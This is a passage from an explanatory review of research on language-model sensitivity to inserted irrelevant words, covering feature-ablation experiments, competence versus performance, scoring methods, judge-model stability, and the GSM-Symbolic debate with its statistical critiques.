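Interactions changed even when the answer did not, which is the most relevant result for inserted words. In most such cases, the majority of important interactions reversed their sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Such large changes alongside a stable answer are another reason not to treat a change in variant features as evidence of disrupted reasoning.

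The method could also measure the effect of an inserted word directly. If "banana" is one of the words, the difference between leaving it visible and masking it is the sum of all interactions that include it. A large contribution from "banana" alone would suggest that it shifts the reply in general, while a large interaction with "6" and "boxes" would suggest that it interferes with the problem. This would take a lot of computation, because the baker problem with "banana" has 19 words and so 2^19, or 524,288, masked versions. Merging words into phrases would reduce the number.

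### An internal test of random words

A causal test would start with questions that a model answers correctly until "banana" is inserted into the prompt. If the model gave free-form answers, researchers could find the first token at which its solution goes wrong.

The next step is to switch off the "banana" feature while leaving the word in the prompt. This can be done with *circuit-tracer*, which can set features to chosen values. The experiment should also control the core features to test whether computation moves away from them.

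| "Banana" feature | Core features | What a restored answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| On | As with the word | No repair; the answer is wrong |
| Off | As with the word | The word's feature causes the error without acting through core features |
| On | As in the clean prompt | The loss of core activity causes the error |
| Off | As in the clean prompt | Little, because this nearly recreates the clean computation |

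The researchers should also try the reverse by switching on the "banana" feature in a clean prompt. If the feature causes the error, the model should sometimes answer incorrectly even though the word is absent.

The word could also act through attention, which standard attribution graphs hold fixed. Kamath and colleagues have added explanations of attention patterns to these graphs, so researchers could check whether "banana" draws attention from the numbers in the problem. Blocking all attention to "banana" would be less informative, because that is almost the same as deleting the word.

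Tests of this kind are feasible for small models. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* proposes to switch features off, change their strength and transfer them between prompts in Gemma-2-2B, and to report the logits before and after. Its evidence so far comes from short factual prompts, not questions with stray words.

Switching off a feature might restore the original answer only because "15" and "24" were nearly tied, in which case almost any disturbance could do the same. Researchers should therefore measure the change in log-odds and, as a control, compare it with the change from switching off an unrelated feature that is equally active.

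## Telling sensitivity to wording from a limit of capability

Suppose a model answers 24 to the baker problem whenever "banana" follows the question. We can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether the model is unable to solve the problem or can solve it but fails because of the word. Psychologists face a similar difficulty with infants and animals, who can't explain their mistakes, and some of their methods carry over to language models.

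### What a system can do and what it does

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" performs badly but still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines' failures.

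Two of his examples illustrate the distinction. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants looked longer at the floating ones, so they evidently expected unsupported objects to fall. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but they may lack the vocal tract for it, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Signing doesn't require a vocal tract, so this failure is much better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak.

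Restricted answers are one such obstacle for machines. Some image classifiers label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they can choose only from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar list, the people's choices agreed with the classifier's more often than chance. Requiring a one-token answer restricts a language model similarly.

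Other failures persist under a fair test. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. The only possible answers were "same" and "different", so the answer format can't explain the failure. Even ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. Firestone concludes that the networks probably lacked the ability, but he allows that another test might reveal it. Any finding of a capability limit depends on which obstacles researchers have thought to remove.

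Performance can also exceed competence. A model that has memorised the baker problem will answer 15 without doing any arithmetic.

### Test conditions that hide ability

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) report that removing task demands matters most for weaker models. Task demands are features of a test that add challenges unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. In the baker problem, the story about rolls and a stray "banana" are both task demands, whereas larger numbers would make the arithmetic itself harder.

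Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned, on four kinds of task. For two of these, they either had the model write an answer or scored whichever of several given answers it assigned the highest probability. For the other two, they either read a word's or sentence's probability directly from the model or asked about it in a prompt. Prompting is more demanding because the model must also interpret the question.

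The less demanding method generally produced higher scores, but its advantage shrank as models grew. This shrinkage was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar judgements, though only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for trick questions, such as finding the price of a coat when a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer ($3) to the correct one ($1.50).

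A small model that loses more accuracy than a large one when "banana" is added to the prompt may be worse at coping with the distraction, not at arithmetic. But whether a demand is separate from the ability being tested depends on the claim. Limiting the answer to one token is a separate obstacle if the claim is that a model can't solve word problems, but part of the task if the claim is that it can't solve them without written working. In the second case, failure could show a real limit of that narrower ability.

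### Scoring that exaggerates sensitivity

The scoring method can also make a model look less able or less stable than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* compares scoring methods for seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format, and all models used greedy decoding. For multiple-choice questions, one method scored the option the model gave the highest probability. The other had a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decide whether the written reply matched the correct answer.

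The difference was largest for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions harder than those in ARC-Easy. Under option-probability scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

The paper also gives the range of the judge's scores as 0.17, which can't be right if the standard deviation is 0.005. For n values with standard deviation s, the range can be at most

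s × √(2n),

which occurs when one value lies at each extreme and the others lie exactly in the middle. For 12 templates this is 0.005 × √24, or about 0.024. A second judge model gave almost the same standard deviation as the first, so the range is probably the mistake. A range of 0.017 would fit.

The judge model may not be necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. A scoring method mainly needs to accept a correct answer in whatever form the model writes it.

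Better scoring also made the ranking of models more consistent. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 for GPQA includes three commercial models. If these outscore the open models under most templates, they raise the correlation without making the order of the open models more stable.

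These results seem to conflict with those of Hu and Frank, who treat comparing the probabilities of given answers as the less demanding method. The choice of models may explain the difference. Hu and Frank's models were trained only to continue text, so the probability of an answer placed directly after the question is a natural measure. The open models in *Flaw or Artifact?* had all received instruction training. Such a model may begin its reply with "The correct answer is", and the probability of "B" as the next token is then a poor guide to the answer it would give. No scoring method can be assumed to suit every model, so researchers need to compare the scores with the actual replies.

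### What a stable average can hide

For each benchmark in *Flaw or Artifact?*, people also marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 88% of the SimpleQA questions and 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA questions. On the other 24 GPQA questions, whether Gemma-2 was right depended on the template.

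The paper presents these labels as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. Agreement across 12 templates is a strict standard, because a model with a 5% chance of departing from its usual result under each template would do so at least once on 46% of questions. But the standard deviation of the averages can't reveal such changes.

Suppose a model answers two questions many times under four wordings, with these rates of correct answers.

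| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% | 55% |
| B | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

If p is the accuracy under one wording and P is the average over all of them, the total variance of a right-or-wrong result is

P(1 − P) = variance of p across wordings + average of p(1 − p).

The total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 for both questions. For question A, every wording is 35 points from the average, so the first term is 0.35², or 0.1225. The second term is the average of 0.09 and 0.16, or 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for about half of the variance in question A and none of it in question B, where all of it comes from variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

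Rewording would help with question A but not with question B. If B has only two options, taking the majority of 101 independent answers would raise accuracy from 55% to about 84%. Under A's two poor wordings, the same majority vote would almost always be wrong.

Estimating the two terms requires repeated answers to each wording. With n answers per wording, chance adds about p(1 − p)/n to the measured variance between wordings. For question B, chance adds 0.012 with 20 answers per wording, about a tenth of the real effect in A. With only one answer per wording, chance adds 0.2475, and all of B's variation would appear to come from wording.

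The human labels allow a rough calculation for real data. The paper reports Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all templates give the same result and 0 when they agree no more than chance predicts. For right-or-wrong labels under 12 templates, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between templates on the same question is

(1 − kappa) × 11/12.

On GPQA, kappa was 0.67, so the share was 30%. On the other five benchmarks, it was between 19% and 25%. Greedy decoding eliminates sampling noise from these figures, though some numerical noise may remain. Good scoring removed most of the apparent sensitivity in average accuracy, but the template still mattered on many individual questions.

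### Judge models are sensitive to wording too

If a judge model does the scoring, its own stability matters. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judge models on 880 items taken from datasets with human labels. Each judge received every item under two instructions intended to mean the same thing, and received each instruction twice. The researchers then calculated

change = agreement across wordings − agreement on the repeated prompt,

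which takes account of how often a judge contradicts itself even when nothing has changed.

| Judge's task | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is factually correct | −5.7 |
| Choose the better of two replies | −4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 |

Models from the same company share training data and methods, so the researchers did not count them as independent evidence. After this adjustment, only the losses for coherence and factual correctness clearly exceeded 2 points, the researchers' threshold for a practically important effect.

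Subtracting a judge's noise can make an erratic judge look stable. When rating coherence, Llama-3-8B always repeated its verdict on an identical prompt, but agreed with itself across wordings only 66.8% of the time, a loss of 33.2 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 5.4 points because it agreed with itself on just 67.0% of identical prompts. Its agreement across wordings was 61.6%, lower than Llama's. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded results from the averages when a judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts was below 90%.

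In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases (25%), covering ten questions and two judges. The two replies in each pair were deliberately close in quality, and each majority came from only 20 trials, so chance could have reversed some of them. Across the whole study, a majority needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability.

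These findings don't overturn the results of *Flaw or Artifact?*. Its judge compared each reply with a known correct answer, a narrower task than any of the four in *JudgeSense*. The judge also used the same instructions for every template on a benchmark, so unusually strict instructions would have lowered all 12 scores together. The wording of the judge's instructions matters more when researchers compare scores from different studies, or when the judge rates quality on a scale, as in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

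### A procedure for diagnosing a failure

When a model's accuracy is low on a prompt that contains an added word, the tests below can separate the possible causes. Their order matters because, for example, comparing several wordings is pointless if the scoring program rejects correct answers.

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers: does the failure disappear when the model can write out its working? | The answer format caused it | The format alone doesn't explain it |
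| Checked scoring: do people find correct answers among the replies marked wrong? | Scoring caused at least part of the loss | The model's final answers are wrong |
| Repeated clean runs: does the model fail about as often without the word? | The word is not the main cause | The added text makes a difference |
| Matched neutral insertions: does a neutral word of the same length and in the same position do as much harm? | Any similar addition has this effect | The meaning or tone of the original word matters |
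| Several wordings: does accuracy vary between fair wordings by more than the noise floor? | The model shows surface sensitivity | The failure doesn't depend on the wordings tested |
| More reasoning: does accuracy rise when the model can reason for longer? | It can solve the problem but needed more computation | If it has failed under every earlier condition as well, this is evidence of a capability limit |

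For example, suppose a model answers the baker problem with "banana" inserted, and 40 of 100 one-token replies are correct. With free-form answers, 85 are scored as correct. A person reads the other 15 and finds six that give the right answer as "fifteen", which the scoring program missed, so the correct total is 91. The same model answers the clean problem correctly in 93 of 100 free-form replies, and a difference of two is well within chance. The answer format and the scoring caused nearly all the errors, so the later tests are unnecessary. Similarly, most of the effect in the single-word experiment disappeared in the free-form rerun.

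A check of the scoring should include replies that the program marked right. A reply may reach the expected answer of 15 without the expected reasoning, for example by dividing 60 by 4, and a program that looks for the number anywhere in the text will accept "not 15".

Deleting the added word is not a separate test because, like restoring the clean tokens of misspelt words, it only recreates the clean prompt.

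The last test increases the amount of reasoning, whereas the first only permits it. Researchers can raise a model's reasoning effort or allow longer replies. If accuracy rises only at high effort, the model has the ability but may not use it under ordinary settings, which could still be a serious problem for users.

Many failures will have more than one cause. A model may guess on half of the questions in a benchmark and get some of the others wrong because of an awkward template. Researchers should therefore apply the tests to individual questions, or at least to groups of questions with similar clean accuracy.

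### Why one success is not enough

Looking for a wording that works makes it easy to mistake luck for ability. A model that guesses among four options has a 75% chance of being wrong each time, so the chance that it succeeds at least once in four tries is

1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68.

If one correct answer under any of four wordings counted as ability, random guessing would earn credit on 68% of the questions. With 20 tries, it would earn credit on 99.7%.

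A better standard is a success rate that guessing would rarely reach. Suppose a model gives 20 independent answers to a four-option question under each wording. A guesser has about a 4% chance of getting at least 9 right under a given wording. If researchers choose the best of four wordings, they need at least 11 correct answers to keep a guesser's chance of passing below 5%. They should then confirm the result with new answers to the same wording.

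A model can have a high success rate just because it favours one option. If it always chooses "B", it will be right every time on a question whose answer is B, so the order of the options should vary. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because the correct choice always came first in its paired comparisons, which made a judge that always chose "A" look perfect.

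Changing the numbers is a good check for memorised answers. If the baker packs 7 boxes instead of 6, the correct answer becomes 19, but a model that has only memorised the original will still answer 15.

### The case that fragile reasoning is not reasoning

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study to change numbers in this way, supports a much harsher view of these failures. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. It tested 25 models with prompts that contained eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps. For 21 of the models, accuracy on the original problems was in the upper part of the range for the new sets, possibly because the originals were in their training data. Changing numbers lowered accuracy more than changing names did.

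They also added statements that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such additions lowered the performance of every model tested, by over 65% in the worst case.

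Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models lack genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data. The argument for this view is strong, because the models had room to write their working, the mistake appears in that working, and 185 is wrong under any scoring method. A system that has learned to associate "but five of them" with subtraction will subtract five, even though anyone who understands counting knows that a small kiwi is still a kiwi. The researchers similarly found that models often turned the word "discount" into a multiplication, whatever the context.

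In one test, several models improved little even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement. These examples showed every step the models needed. Some models with lower scores on the ordinary problems did much better. If the models that improved little had the ability and it was only hidden, such direct help would probably have brought it out.

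The distinction between competence and performance can also become an excuse, because someone defending a model can blame each failure on some obstacle and keep looking for a wording that works. Users write one prompt and act on the answer, so a model that gets a problem wrong whenever the prompt mentions an irrelevant detail serves them badly, even if it can solve the problem without that detail. Newer models also have this weakness. In the 2026 economics exam, a misleading detail lowered accuracy with or without reasoning.

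### What the critics of GSM-Symbolic found

The paper soon drew statistical criticism from Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), who used it as a case study in *Towards more rigorous evaluations* to argue for more careful statistics in research on language models.

One weak point in the evidence is the variation between the 50 sets of problems. Accuracy differed by more than 12 percentage points between the best and worst sets for Gemma-2-9B, and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues found any variation notable, since the reasoning steps stayed the same. But suppose a model solves each problem with an independent probability of 80%. Its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18. The observed variation is therefore no greater than occasional slips would produce, so it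 shows that the models were inconsistent but not that they were incapable of the reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models. Their statistical model estimates the probability p of a correct answer from

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × new + u.

Here "new" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and u lets each of the 100 templates have its own difficulty. The coefficient b was statistically significant in only 8 of the 20 models.

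Although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the number ranges similar, Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. The baker problem, with 6, 4 and 9, scores 0.78 + 0.60 + 0.95 = 2.33. With 16, 14 and 19, it would score 3.63, and the arithmetic would be harder even though the steps are the same. After they accounted for number size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

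The size of the numbers could also help explain why 21 of the 25 original models did worse on the new versions. All the models took the same 100 original problems, so if those problems had easier numbers, most models would do better on them for that reason alone. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse on the new versions, at least 21 would do worse only about once in 2,000 times, but that doesn't rule out easier numbers as the cause.

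For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant with any of four alternative prompts. Two of these prompts had the model write a short program to do the arithmetic. But the change also lost significance when the researchers only reworded the worked examples. Difficulty with arithmetic is therefore not the only possible explanation, and the original result may depend partly on the particular prompt.

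This criticism has limits. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests, so eight suggest a real change in some models. A non-significant result also doesn't show that nothing changed, especially when the comparison depends on only 100 original problems. Długosz and colleagues' results weaken the claim that new names and numbers reveal a general lack of reasoning, but they don't bear on the kiwi problem, because the irrelevant statements were not tested.

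### Where the two views differ

Both sides can accept that models make these mistakes and that they matter to users. They disagree partly about what "reasoning" means. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, but in practice they apply a stricter standard, under which changing names or adding irrelevant remarks should make no difference. Psychological studies cited by Shi and colleagues show that people don't always meet that standard either.

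There is also a factual disagreement about why the models fail. If a distraction only interferes with an ability the model has, changing the conditions should recover many of the lost answers. Shi and colleagues found some recovery when they told a model to ignore irrelevant information, and more when they took a majority vote over 20 answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues found little recovery in several models when they supplied worked examples. The two studies used different models, distractions and kinds of help, so they don't settle the disagreement.

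Repeating the kiwi problem many times would be a more direct test. If a model subtracts the five kiwis by habit, most of its wrong answers should be 185, and a majority vote may not correct the mistake. If the statement makes the model less reliable, its wrong answers should vary more, and voting or further reasoning should help. Researchers could then replace "five of them were a bit smaller" with a statement of the same length that contains no number.

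Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how often it fails on the prompts people write, whatever the cause. But a developer choosing between a better prompt and further training needs to know whether the model already has the ability.

The argument about the kiwi problem also applies only weakly to random words. The remark about small kiwis includes a number and suggests a way to use it, while a random word such as "banana" does neither. A model that fails when "banana" appears has therefore not necessarily made the same kind of mistake.
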